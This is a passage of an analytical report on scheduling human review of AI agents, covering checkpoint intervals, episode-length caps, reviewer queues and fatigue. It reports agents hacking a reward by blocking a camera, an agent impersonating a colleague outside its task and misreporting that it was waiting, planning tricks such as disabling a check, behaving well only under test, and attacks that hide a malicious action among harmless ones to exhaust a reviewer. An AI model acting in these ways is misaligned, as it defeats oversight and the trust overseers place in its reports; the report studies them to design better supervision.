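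Suppose the invented job's two expected errors are spread unevenly, one in the first 8 hours and one in the other 32, so that the early error rate is four times the later one. Applying the interval formula to each part gives three episodes of 2 hours 40 minutes and then five of 6 hours 24 minutes. The expected cost is about $927, compared with about $956 for eight equal episodes of five hours. The uneven schedule saves 3%, which would hardly cover the cost of estimating two error rates.

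A manager often doesn't know the success rates at the start, so Zhou and colleagues suggest beginning with a cautious estimate and updating it after each verified step. If the initial estimate counts as ten past steps, seven of them correct, the estimated success rate is 0.70 and the model places a check after almost every step. After 20 correct steps in a row, the estimate is 27/30, or 0.90, and the checks spread out. The early checks are closer together because the manager is still learning how good the agent is, whether or not the agent makes more errors early.

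### Gaps that never shrink

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, use a different argument to reach a schedule with early checks. In their model, an agent builds something in T stages, such as the sections of a report, from a brief that only partly conveys what the person wants. The person can review the work K times, and K is fixed in advance. The model makes five assumptions.

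1. What the person wants from a later stage doesn't depend on the drafts the agent writes between reviews.
2. After any review, the expected error r stages later is the same function ρ(r), whether the review came early or late in the task.
3. When a review covers a stretch of work, the revision leaves a fixed fraction κ of its error, with κ between 0 and 1.
4. ρ(r) rises with r, so the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone.
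5. A review costs more the later it comes, because the draft is longer.

Luo and Ding prove that under these assumptions, the gaps before successive reviews never get shorter in the best schedule. If a gap of five stages comes before a gap of two, swapping them leaves the total errors in the two gaps unchanged and moves only the review between them. That review now happens three stages earlier, when the draft is shorter and takes less work to review. The same kind of swap improves any schedule in which a gap is shorter than the one before it. The theorem doesn't cover the stages after the last review, which nobody checks. If the work of a review rises fast enough along the task, the best schedule puts all K reviews in the first K stages and leaves the remaining stages unreviewed.

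The result depends on the fifth assumption, because the swap gains nothing if a review costs the same wherever it falls. Luo and Ding prove that when reviews cost almost nothing, the gaps before reviews differ by at most one stage.

Their scheduling algorithm illustrates the effect. It assumes that error grows in proportion to the distance from the last review and that review effort is proportional to the length of the draft. Besides T and K, its only inputs are κ and η, the ratio of the burden of reading one more stage to the speed of the agent's drift. Each of the K gaps starts with one stage, and the stretch after the last review starts with none. The algorithm then assigns the remaining stages one at a time, each to the place where it adds the least to the combined penalty for error and review. Adding a stage to a gap of n stages increases the penalty by κ(n + 1) for the extra error,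 plus η for every review that the stage delays. Adding one to an unreviewed stretch of n stages increases it by n + 1.

In a task with ten stages, three reviews, κ = 0.2 and η = 0.4, giving each gap one stage leaves seven to place. Placing the first of these raises the cost by 1.6 in the first gap, 1.2 in the second, 0.8 in the third and 1.0 after the last review. The increase is largest in the first gap because lengthening it delays all three reviews. The first spare stage therefore goes in the third gap. Once all seven are placed, the gaps are 1, 3 and 5 stages long, so the reviews come after stages 1, 4 and 9 and the last stage is unreviewed.

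Now suppose that the reviewer reads only what is new since the previous review. She then reads each stage once, so an extra stage before the final review adds η once, whichever gap it falls in. With the same κ and η, the procedure gives gaps of 3, 3 and 3, and reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9. A manager choosing between these schedules should therefore find out whether the team's reviewers reread approved work. "Measuring the agent's error rate and the cost of a review" calculates how much rereading adds to the load.

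### Ten stages and three reviews

Luo and Ding tested five schedules of three reviews, and one with no reviews, on two kinds of work. In the first test, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers one paragraph at a time, knowing only each paper's title and abstract. A stronger model played the human reviewer and based its feedback on the published section. The same model then scored the finished text from 1 to 10 on coverage and accuracy. In the second test, an agent built ten web pages section by section, and another model played both the human reviewer, who knew the intended design, and the judge.

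| Reviews after stages | Related-work score | Draft read (tokens) | Web-page score | Draft read (stages) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | **7.74** | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | **5.06** | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Luo and Ding conclude that the results agree with the principle, because the schedules with the best balance of score and reading load all have gaps that don't shrink. But the test could hardly have contradicted the principle, since only the schedule with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 has a shrinking gap. Even the roughly equal schedule, with reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8, satisfies the theorem, because its gaps are 2, 3 and 3.

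The related-work scores barely distinguish the schedules. Every schedule with at least one review scored between 4.86 and 5.06, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18, and three reviews near the end did as well as any other schedule. The ranking on this task comes almost entirely from the amount of draft read, which Luo and Ding chose to measure by counting the whole draft at every review. For the web pages, they added up the stage numbers instead of measuring the review load. This builds the fifth assumption into the scoring.

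The web pages provide better evidence for early reviews. Pages reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74, more than a point above pages with three late reviews, although nobody checked the last four sections. Their lead over pages reviewed at roughly equal intervals was 0.18, less than its standard error. Early feedback probably helped because it showed the agent what the person wanted from the whole page, including the parts not yet built. The theorem leaves out this benefit because its second assumption is that every review has the same effect on later work. If feedback on stage 1 does help more than feedback on stage 8, early checks make sense even for a reviewer who never rereads anything.

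### When errors enter

Studies of failed runs also seem to support early checks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and record the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from the fault to its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

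An early first fault doesn't show that agents make more errors early, though. If a run contains several errors at random moments, the first will usually come early. If errors occur at a constant rate, with two expected over the invented 40-hour job, the median first error among jobs with at least one error comes at about hour 11, or 28% of the way through. A constant rate of three to four errors per run would put the median at 18%. The study covers only failed runs and identifies only the earliest fault in each, so it can't show how the error rate changes along a run.

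It does show that agents leave their mistakes in place for a long time. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) also found that agents that chose each action step by step rarely recovered from an early wrong turn, even in fully predictable environments. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents rarely caught and corrected their first mistake. But about 43% of failed runs in that paper had no decisive first mistake. The failure built up gradually, so one good review near the start would not save those runs.

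Wang and colleagues judged that restoring a saved state from just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again, so the reviewer would have had to change the instructions.

### Checks triggered by events

A program can monitor the agent and call for a check when something looks wrong, instead of using checkpoints fixed in advance. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests this on agents that operate a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. A small, cheap model does the work by default. After every step, two even smaller programs read the agent's recent reasoning and actions. One estimates whether the agent is stuck, for example because it keeps repeating the same click, and if so, a large model takes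 over. The other estimates whether the agent has just reached a milestone. If so, the large model compares the current screen and the recent steps with the task, and takes over if the agent has drifted from it.

Wei and colleagues compared this with having the same large model check every three, five or seven steps, and reported results for the best of the three intervals. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the agent succeeded 58.2% of the time with triggered checks, at about $0.05 per task, and 55.1% of the time with regular checks, at $0.07. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, it succeeded 58.8% of the time with triggered checks, at $0.21, and 52.5% with regular checks, at $0.24. The researchers think the gap is wider on WebArena because its tasks take only about ten steps, so a fixed interval easily misses the important moments.

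The comparison is somewhat biased towards the triggers. The triggered system used two kinds of signal while the regular one only counted steps, so part of the advantage may come from detecting that an agent is stuck, which a regular schedule could also include. The checker is also a larger model that is always available and costs cents to run. A person has to leave her own work for an unplanned call, and in the invented job each call takes a fixed $25 of her time.

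False alarms and missed events therefore matter more when the checker is a person. The detector for stuck agents found 92% of the cases, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The milestone detector found 65% of the milestones, and only 59% of its alarms were correct. These figures measure agreement with a stronger model's labels, which are uncertain for milestones.

Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows what each kind of trigger would catch. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. A detector for stuck agents would probably have noticed the waiting. But by then the agent had already renamed its account, and restoring the agent's own state would not have undone that. Only a check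 before the agent edited the user directory, an action outside its task, would have prevented the renaming.

### Choosing a schedule

Actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, paying a supplier or writing to customers, need a check beforehand, whatever the checkpoint interval. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for such actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy, since their model accounts only for time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also directs human attention to moments of high uncertainty and to actions that affect people other than the one who assigned the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise ties approval points to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

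Equal gaps are a sensible default for the rest of the chain when reviewers read only new work and error rates in the log don't differ much. An early check is worth adding when the brief is incomplete, the agent is new to the team, or the first episode produces a design that everything else will follow. In the invented job, placing the first of eight reviews after two hours and spacing the other seven equally raises the expected cost only from $942 to about $951, compared with eight equal episodes, even if the early work is no riskier than the rest. If reviewers have to reread the whole draft, the later gaps should also grow. A team can spot this in its review log, where the minutes per review will rise through the chain even when the episodes are equally long.

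Aiming checks at weak steps is worthwhile only when the differences between steps are large and the team knows about them in advance. In the hypothetical job, a fourfold difference saved 3%, so a twofold one isn't worth the trouble. When a short stretch is much worse than the rest, such as the one database migration in a week of routine edits, the checkpoint belongs at the end of that stretch, before other work builds on it.

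Event triggers suit chains in which a program or another model does the checking. They also suit signals that a detector can recognise reliably, such as repeated actions. The milestone detector missed about a third of the milestones, so a team that relies on triggers should also set a maximum gap between reviews, after which someone checks the work even if no trigger has fired.

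## What a safety cap on episode length costs

The formulas for choosing a review interval minimise time or money. Young's rule counts computer hours, the model that Zhou and colleagues tested on 48 people counts a person's seconds, and the cost law of Zhao and colleagues counts model calls and checks. None of them includes the risk that an agent learns to plan over long stretches, so an eight-hour episode is worse than a five-hour one only because more work has to be redone.

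Leaving the risk out of the calculation matters more as agents improve. In the invented 40-hour job, the cheapest interval would rise from 5.3 hours to about 11 if the agent made a quarter as many errors. Farquhar and colleagues, however, expect the safe length to shrink. A weak agent may be safe over a long step, but the safe step for a strongly superhuman one may be very short, and they don't know how short.

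### A charge or a cap

A manager can add the risk to the formula as a term that rises with episode length and minimise the sum, or she can set a cap and minimise the ordinary cost among the intervals it allows. Expected cost falls as the interval lengthens towards k*, so if the cap is shorter than k*, the lowest-cost interval is the cap itself. A cap longer than k*, such as eight hours in the invented job, adds no cost until the agent improves enough for k* to exceed it.

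A cap that keeps episodes shorter than the cheapest length implies a price on the risk of longer ones. At two hours, lengthening the episodes would save money at a rate of about $219 per extra hour, so a manager who stops there is acting as if each further hour added at least $219 of risk to the job. The implied price is $79 at three hours and $971 at one hour. A manager who can't put a price on the risk directly can at least ask whether the one her cap implies is absurd.

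Developers already use both caps and length penalties in training, but for a different purpose. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes fixed step budgets, penalties that grow once a response passes a set length, and a method called LEASH that raises its penalty when responses exceed a target length and lowers it when they fall short. LEASH in effect searches for the penalty that matches a given cap. These methods are meant to stop models from writing too much, which wastes computation and lets errors build up.

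Farquhar and colleagues compare discounting with a hard cutoff as ways to limit how far ahead an agent plans. Discounting makes rewards count a little less with each step into the future, so distant ones keep some influence. The cutoff directly counts only rewards from the next M steps. When M is more than one, later rewards still have a slight indirect influence, because they shape the agent's later steps in training, and the present step depends on how those later steps will go. The researchers expect this to be less harmful than ordinary long-horizon training but call the effect hard to predict.

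### The price of a cap in the invented job

The figures below assume that a person reviews the work after every episode. The three-hour row divides 40 hours into thirteen and a third episodes. Fourteen equal episodes of just under three hours would cost about 8% more than the minimum instead of 7%.

| Longest episode allowed | Expected cost | Increase over $942 | Agent's share of the cost | Reviewer's time (hours) |
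| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap (5 hours) | $942 | | $514 | 4.3 |
| 3 hours | $1,007 | 7% | $465 | 5.4 |
| 2 hours | $1,142 | 21% | $442 | 7.0 |
| 1 hour | $1,612 | 71% | $421 | 11.9 |
| 30 minutes | $2,597 | 176% | $410 | 21.9 |

Shorter episodes save money only by reducing rejected work, which costs $208 at five hours, so no cap can save more than that. The fixed cost of review per agent-hour rises without limit as episodes get shorter. Each review costs $25 before the reviewer reads anything, which adds $5 to every agent-hour at a five-hour interval, $12.50 at two hours, $25 at one hour and $50 at half an hour.

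Shortening episodes from five hours to four adds $50 of fixed cost and saves $35 of rework, a net increase of $15. Shortening them from two hours to one adds $500 and saves about $30, a net increase of about $470. A manager can therefore cut episodes from five hours to three cheaply, but cutting them from two hours to one is expensive.

The same cap raises cost by a larger percentage when the agent makes fewer errors. If the agent made a quarter as many errors, the cheapest chain would cost about $716 and a two-hour cap would raise that to $1,059, a 48% increase compared with 21% for today's agent. The capped job would still cost less than it does with today's agent.

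### Cutting the fixed cost instead

A team that finds a one-hour cap too expensive can lengthen the episodes or shorten the fixed time it takes to start and finish each review. Lifting the cap saves $670 and brings the job to $942, the minimum with 15 minutes of fixed time per review. Keeping the cap and cutting the fixed time to 5 minutes saves about $701, which brings the job to $911 and reduces the reviewer's time from 11.9 hours to 4.9.

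With a five-minute fixed cost, the cheapest interval is about 3.2 hours, and the job costs $748 at that interval. The one-hour cap still adds 22% to this cost, while a two-hour cap adds only 3%.

The same formula gives the longest fixed review time per episode at which a capped chain costs no more than the old minimum. It is 12.5 minutes for a three-hour cap, 9.6 minutes for a two-hour cap, 5.4 minutes for a one-hour cap and 2.9 minutes for a 30-minute cap. This assumes that the reviewer catches as many errors as before. If she saves the ten minutes by no longer running the program, the $911 leaves out the cost of the errors she now misses. "Reducing review work without lengthening episodes" covers savings that don't have this problem.

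### How the risk might depend on length

A cap is justified only if it reduces the risk, and nobody has measured how the risk varies with episode length. Suppose an agent can spend x hours on some improper preparation, such as disabling a check, that earns nothing at first but multiplies its rate of reward by g afterwards. In an episode of H hours, the preparation increases the agent's total reward if g(H − x) > H, or equivalently if H > gx/(g − 1). A trick that takes two hours to set up and then doubles the rate of reward is therefore worthwhile only in episodes longer than four hours, so a three-hour cap would remove the incentive to use it but a cap of four and a half hours would not.

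The camera game in the MONA paper had this kind of threshold, since agents learned to block the camera only once their horizon was long enough. A real agent could have many possible tricks, each with its own set-up time and reward. The number worth using would then rise gradually with episode length, and every reduction in length would rule out some of them. Thresholds also change with the agent's speed. If the agent becomes twice as fast, the two-hour set-up takes one hour and the trick becomes worthwhile in episodes longer than two hours, even under the same cap.

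A shorter horizon may change the kind of power an agent seeks as well as the amount. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses idealised agents and finds that how power-seeking an action is depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. An agent that values only the present moment gains the most power, in the paper's formal sense, by moving to states with the most immediate options, while one that values all future moments equally can gain the most by staying where it is.

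In the invented job, R is the expected harm from long planning at five hours. If harm is proportional to episode length, a three-hour cap removes 40% of it for $65, which is better than no cap when R is above about $163. A two-hour cap removes 60% for $200 and is better than no cap when R is above $334. A one-hour cap removes 80% for $670, and R must be above $838 for it to be better than no cap. If all the harm instead appears at a threshold of two and a half hours, the three-hour cap costs $65 and removes none of it. The two-hour cap removes all of it for $200, and the one-hour cap costs $470 more for no added benefit.

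If a manager believes there is a threshold and thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and five hours, a three-hour cap has a 40% chance of being below it. The cap therefore removes 40% of the harm on average, the same as in the proportional case. Not knowing the shape of the risk is thus a poor reason to put off a modest cap. Measuring it would still be useful, since it could show that the cap is too high to help or lower than necessary.

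The experiment suggested in "How a shorter episode limits an agent's planning horizon" could tell the two shapes apart if the episode lengths were closely spaced, such as half an hour, one, two, three, four, six and eight hours. The researchers would plant tricks with known set-up times in the tasks and count how often each copy used them. A threshold would appear as a jump between two neighbouring lengths. Each trick would have to be plotted separately, because several sharp jumps at different lengths average out to a smooth curve. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 trials at each length. Each length would also need several training runs, because two copies trained in the same way can turn out differently. The experiment would be expensive, and it could test only tricks that the researchers had thought of.

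### Caps on training and caps on deployed runs

The organisation that deploys the agent pays the costs in the table because it employs the reviewer. The agent's planning horizon depends on its training episodes, and a developer that shortens them bears most of the cost itself.

One burden on the developer is approval, since halving the length of training episodes doubles the number of approvals needed for the same hours of practice. A developer can automate approvals or put more effort into each one. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training doesn't have to happen in real time, so an approval could come from a prediction market or a research project. Performance can also suffer if the approval is poor. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports that agents in the camera game hacked the reward 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with ideal approval. With the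 best learned approval model, the agents didn't hack either, but they did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, far less often than with ideal approval. These were small pilot runs, so the gap might shrink with more training.

The developer also gives up some ability on long tasks. The theoretical part of *h1* assumes that each depth of a long problem needs its own skill, which training at shallower depths can't improve. On that assumption, training a model on four-hour episodes doesn't improve the skills needed only in the sixth hour. A customer who also runs the model for four hours at a time never needs those skills, so the loss would show mainly in work that is hard to divide into shorter episodes. The proof relies on this assumption and doesn't test it.

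Training on longer episodes isn't always better. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, the agents trained on the longest recordings were the most persistent when a task needed recovery, but they were also the ones that broke solutions they had already found. Long episodes with a single reward at the end can also trap agents in repetitive, safe behaviour, though *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports this from one earlier study and does not present it as a general law. The developer would lose little from a cap near the length at which training stops helping.

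A training cap raises customers' costs by making the agent less reliable. If the cap doubled the error rate in the invented job, the cheapest chain would cost about $1,162, close to the $1,142 that the original agent costs under a two-hour cap on deployed runs. But the customer would attribute the cost to a mediocre agent, not to the training cap.

### Proposed limits on run length

No developer, standards body or regulator appears to have capped run length in order to restrict planning, although a company could have such a rule in an unpublished internal policy. The closest proposal is in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025, IBM Research). Developers or deployers would give a regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, an "autonomy limit" on how many it may take in a row before a human has to intervene, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An agent that reached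 the limit could consult a person and continue under supervision.

Osogami would measure length in actions and suggests counting only those with effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software. Unlike a limit in hours, a limit in actions doesn't loosen as agents get faster. When one agent passes its results to another, he would count their actions together, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a long run into a chain of short ones with no person in between. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

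The limit would rise to T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. This works if the risk rises smoothly. If a harmful plan becomes worthwhile only from the hundredth action onwards, a perfect record at 99 actions would not reveal it. An agent that recognises a test may also behave well until the test is over. Osogami raises this second problem and offers the length rule as a baseline for further work. He accepts that the rule would slow the growth of agents' autonomy, and says this is the intention.

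Other proposals restrict the agent's capability instead of its running time. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises an article in *Science* by Michael Cohen and colleagues, who want governments to ban the building of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. Osogami notes that the only specific test of capability the article suggests is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act uses the same measure and presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Both rules would treat a model the same whether it ran for ten minutes or a week.

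Some short limits exist for commercial reasons. ChatBotKit, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, stops every run started through its integrations after 15 minutes. An agent that hasn't finished can try again later in a new conversation, without the old one's assumptions, which the company says makes the work more reliable. In the invented job, 15-minute episodes with a review after each would cost about $4,590. ChatBotKit's limit doesn't require anyone to review a run when it ends, so its customers can have short runs without paying for frequent reviews.

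## Staffing the checkpoints

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer is free as soon as an episode ends and checks her twentieth episode of the day as carefully as her first. Neither is likely once a team runs several agents at a time. The hypothetical 40-hour job needs 4.3 hours of review with five-hour episodes and 11.9 hours with episodes capped at one hour, and someone has to be at work, free and reasonably fresh when each review falls due.

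### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers worked on this question long before language models could do a day's work. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep running. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot stays useful without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person needs to set it going again. She can attend to other robots while the first one works, so

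fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot works alone for ten minutes (its neglect time) and then needs two minutes of instructions, one person can run six such robots, which is a fan-out of six. In 2005 Jacob Crandall, with Olsen and Goodrich, extended the idea to mixed teams. One person can run such a team if each robot's neglect time is at least as long as the time she spends on all the others. An agent on 30-minute episodes will therefore sit idle whenever another agent's review takes 45 minutes, even if the reviewer has plenty of free time over the day.

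A robot's neglect time (NT) depends mostly on the robot, but in a chain the manager sets it, because the agent stops at the checkpoint whether or not it could have gone on. NT is then the review interval k, and IT is the length of one review, F + v·k. With hourly reviews of the invented job, the formula gives 60/17 + 1 = 4.5 agents. One of them is always idle while the reviewer checks its work, so she keeps 3.5 agents working. The table counts only working agents.

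| Review interval | Length of one review | Agents one fully occupied reviewer keeps working | The same, if agents run day and night and she works one eight-hour shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 16 min | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 hour | 17 min | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 hours | 19 min | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 hours | 25 min | 12 | 4.0 |
| 8 hours | 31 min | 15.5 | 5.2 |

The last column assumes she works every day of the week. If she works five days and the agents work seven, she can keep up with 0.8 agents at a one-hour interval and 2.9 at a five-hour interval.

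Each further increase in the review interval adds fewer working agents. The number of working agents is k/(F + v·k), which cannot exceed 1/v, or 30 agents in the example. If the reviewer read every line, at the 24 minutes per agent-hour estimated earlier, she would keep 1.5 agents working with hourly reviews, 2.2 with five-hourly ones, and never more than 2.5. One person can therefore supervise a dozen agents only if she leaves most of their output unread.

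Rework doesn't change these numbers much, because a repeated episode needs a review like any other, but it does reduce the amount of accepted work. At a five-hour interval, an agent needs 1.28 attempts per episode on average, so the 12 working agents produce about as much accepted work as nine that never erred.

The formula also assumes that the person is never late and never confused. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the missing delays for one operator controlling several unmanned aircraft in simulation. An aircraft may wait because the operator is reorienting herself, is busy with another aircraft, or has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs her. Including these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%, and loss of awareness caused most of the delay. The figure may not carry over to code review, where an agent can announce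 that it has finished. But a reviewer with twelve chains in progress has twelve designs to remember, so the hypothetical 15 minutes of fixed time would probably increase.

### Waiting for the reviewer

A fully occupied reviewer is also a bad idea, because episodes don't end at convenient moments. The simplest model in queueing theory has one server and random arrivals. If a review takes S minutes on average and the reviewer is busy a fraction ρ of the time, an episode waits on average

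S × ρ/(1 − ρ)

minutes before its review begins. At 80% utilisation the multiplier is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a 17-minute review comes after a 68-minute wait. The agent worked for an hour and then stood idle for longer than that. At 50% utilisation the wait would be 17 minutes, and at 90% it would be 153.

These waits add up along a chain. Without rework, the 40-hour job reviewed hourly would take 40 × (60 + 68 + 17) minutes, or about 97 hours from start to finish. With five-hour episodes, the wait at 80% utilisation rises to 100 minutes, but there are only eight waits, so the job would take about 57 hours.

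The model makes some strong assumptions. The reviewer handles episodes in order of arrival, has no other work, and takes no breaks. Episodes end at random times, and review times vary widely around their mean, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 17 minutes, the average wait would fall by half, to 34 minutes.

The most important assumption is that new episodes keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue gets. This fits a team whose agents start another task while the last one awaits review, or whose tasks come from many people. If each agent instead stops until its own review is done, the queue can't keep growing, because waiting agents don't produce more work to review. Five such agents on hourly episodes, with the same kind of random variation, would keep the reviewer busy 84% of the time and wait about 24 minutes for each review. Twelve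 agents on five-hour episodes would keep her busy 80% of the time and wait about 49 minutes. The queues are shorter, but the five agents are idle about 40% of the time and the twelve about 20%.

Sharing one queue between two reviewers cuts the average wait at 80% utilisation from 68 minutes to about 30, because an episode waits only when both are busy. This works only if either reviewer can easily pick up any chain. If each reviewer took five minutes longer on a colleague's chains, and those chains made up half of their reviews, each would be busy 92% of the time and the average wait would be about 104 minutes, longer than with separate queues.

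Nights make the mismatch worse. An agent that finishes an episode at six in the evening waits until nine the next morning for review. Suppose the reviewer works from nine to five and always reviews promptly. An agent running one-hour episodes completes seven a day, the last one after she leaves, and needs six working days to do 40 hours of work. With five-hour episodes, it completes two a day, or ten hours of work, and finishes in four days. To work around the clock, each agent would need other chains to switch to, and unreviewed episodes would pile up overnight.

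Ten agents working around the clock would produce 1,680 agent-hours a week. At 80% utilisation, reviewing that work would take about 15 full-time people with a checkpoint every hour, or between four and five with a checkpoint every five hours. The ten agents would cost $16,800 a week at the invented price, and 15 reviewers would cost $60,000.

### Reviewers who get tired

The queueing model treats every review as equally good. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) asks what happens if review quality falls as the reviewer's load rises. The paper considers a guard, a program that checks each action an agent proposes, such as running a command or deploying code, and either allows it or escalates it to a person. A guard that escalates five hundred actions a day may be no safer than one that escalates five, because by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer may be approving without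 reading.

Turan models the reviewer's reliability, the chance that she stops a dangerous action put in front of her, as

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests she has already handled and C is her capacity. She makes no mistakes up to C requests. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%, where it stays. With a capacity of 25, that happens at the 65th request.

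Turan labelled 125 actions by hand and deliberately chose many hard cases. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. A language model gave the less clear-cut actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and the guard escalated everything above a threshold. Turan then varied the threshold and counted how many dangerous actions the guard or the tired reviewer let through.

| Reviewer's capacity (requests) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
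| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every reviewer capacity, safety is highest when the guard escalates fewer than all of the actions. But the best guard still escalates 64% of the 125 actions, which sends the reviewer 80 requests, far more than her capacity of 10 or 25. This share is high largely because 83 of the actions were dangerous. Even a guard that identified dangerous actions perfectly would do best to escalate all 83 (66%), because the modelled reviewer always has at least a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous action, while nobody stops one that the guard lets through. If dangerous actions were rarer, a good guard would escalate a smaller share.

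An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. A guard that escalated 26% of routine actions resisted the attack until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless requests.

Nobody measured the fatigue curve on people. Turan says that its shape is an assumption and that the peak below full escalation follows directly from it. The curve's starting point is generous, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and the formula doesn't account for rest. The three reviewers whose disagreement Turan measured were language models playing different personalities. The paper develops a plausible idea carefully, but its numbers shouldn't be used to set staffing levels.

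The curve also depends on the number of requests, whatever their length. A reviewer who spends 17 minutes on each hourly episode can do at most 28 in an eight-hour shift, barely more than the middle capacity in the table. If her capacity were ten, she would miss about 12% of bad episodes over the day. With five-hour episodes, she would do 19 reviews and miss about 5%. Short episodes would therefore tire her more than long ones for the same hours of work. If fatigue instead depends on hours spent reading, this difference disappears, and the paper gives no way to tell which is true.

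### What is known about people

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of them within the first half hour, so a decline like Turan's does occur in monotonous watching. A reviewer who runs a program and reads a design does more varied work and may stay attentive for longer.

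As agents improve and errors become rarer, reviewers may miss a larger share of them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. In the invented job, 22% of five-hour episodes contain an error. If the agent made a quarter as many errors, only 6% would, and the reviewer might catch a smaller share of them because she had stopped expecting any. The formulas in "Calculating the interval between reviews" use the same chance of missing a bad episode however rare bad episodes are. Searching pictures is very different from reading code, so the size of the effect in review is unknown.

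Turan believes that no study has yet fitted the curve to people who approve agents' actions. The closest thing to a test comes from companies whose reviewers suddenly had much more to read.

### One company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

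Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they first used AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI tools raised output 1.46-fold, but they are surer of the direction than the size because developers chose when to start using the tools.

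The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. He and colleagues found that the company coped mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because total volume also grew, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

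The median human reviewer's approvals without comment also roughly doubled over the period, while she kept writing comments in about three reviews a month. She seems to have had a fixed amount of attention for reviews. But she didn't necessarily miss more errors, because she may have saved her comments for the changes that needed them, and the AI reviewers may already have caught the easy mistakes.

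Careful review stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes went through careful review. Pull requests the company labelled AI-authored also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. Most of the extra time came after a person had started the review, which the simple queue model above doesn't cover.

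### Seven hundred companies and a hundred thousand developers

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard used records from Jellyfish, which sells analytics for software teams, to compare each firm before and after it adopted AI tools. The data covered 300 million work events from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After agents arrived, lines of code rose 30% and pull requests rose 23%, but the rate at which companies completed planned tasks and features didn't change by a statistically significant amount.

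The average time to review and merge a pull request rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and comments per request rose 35%. The share of employees who did reviews rose 14%, while total employment didn't change significantly.

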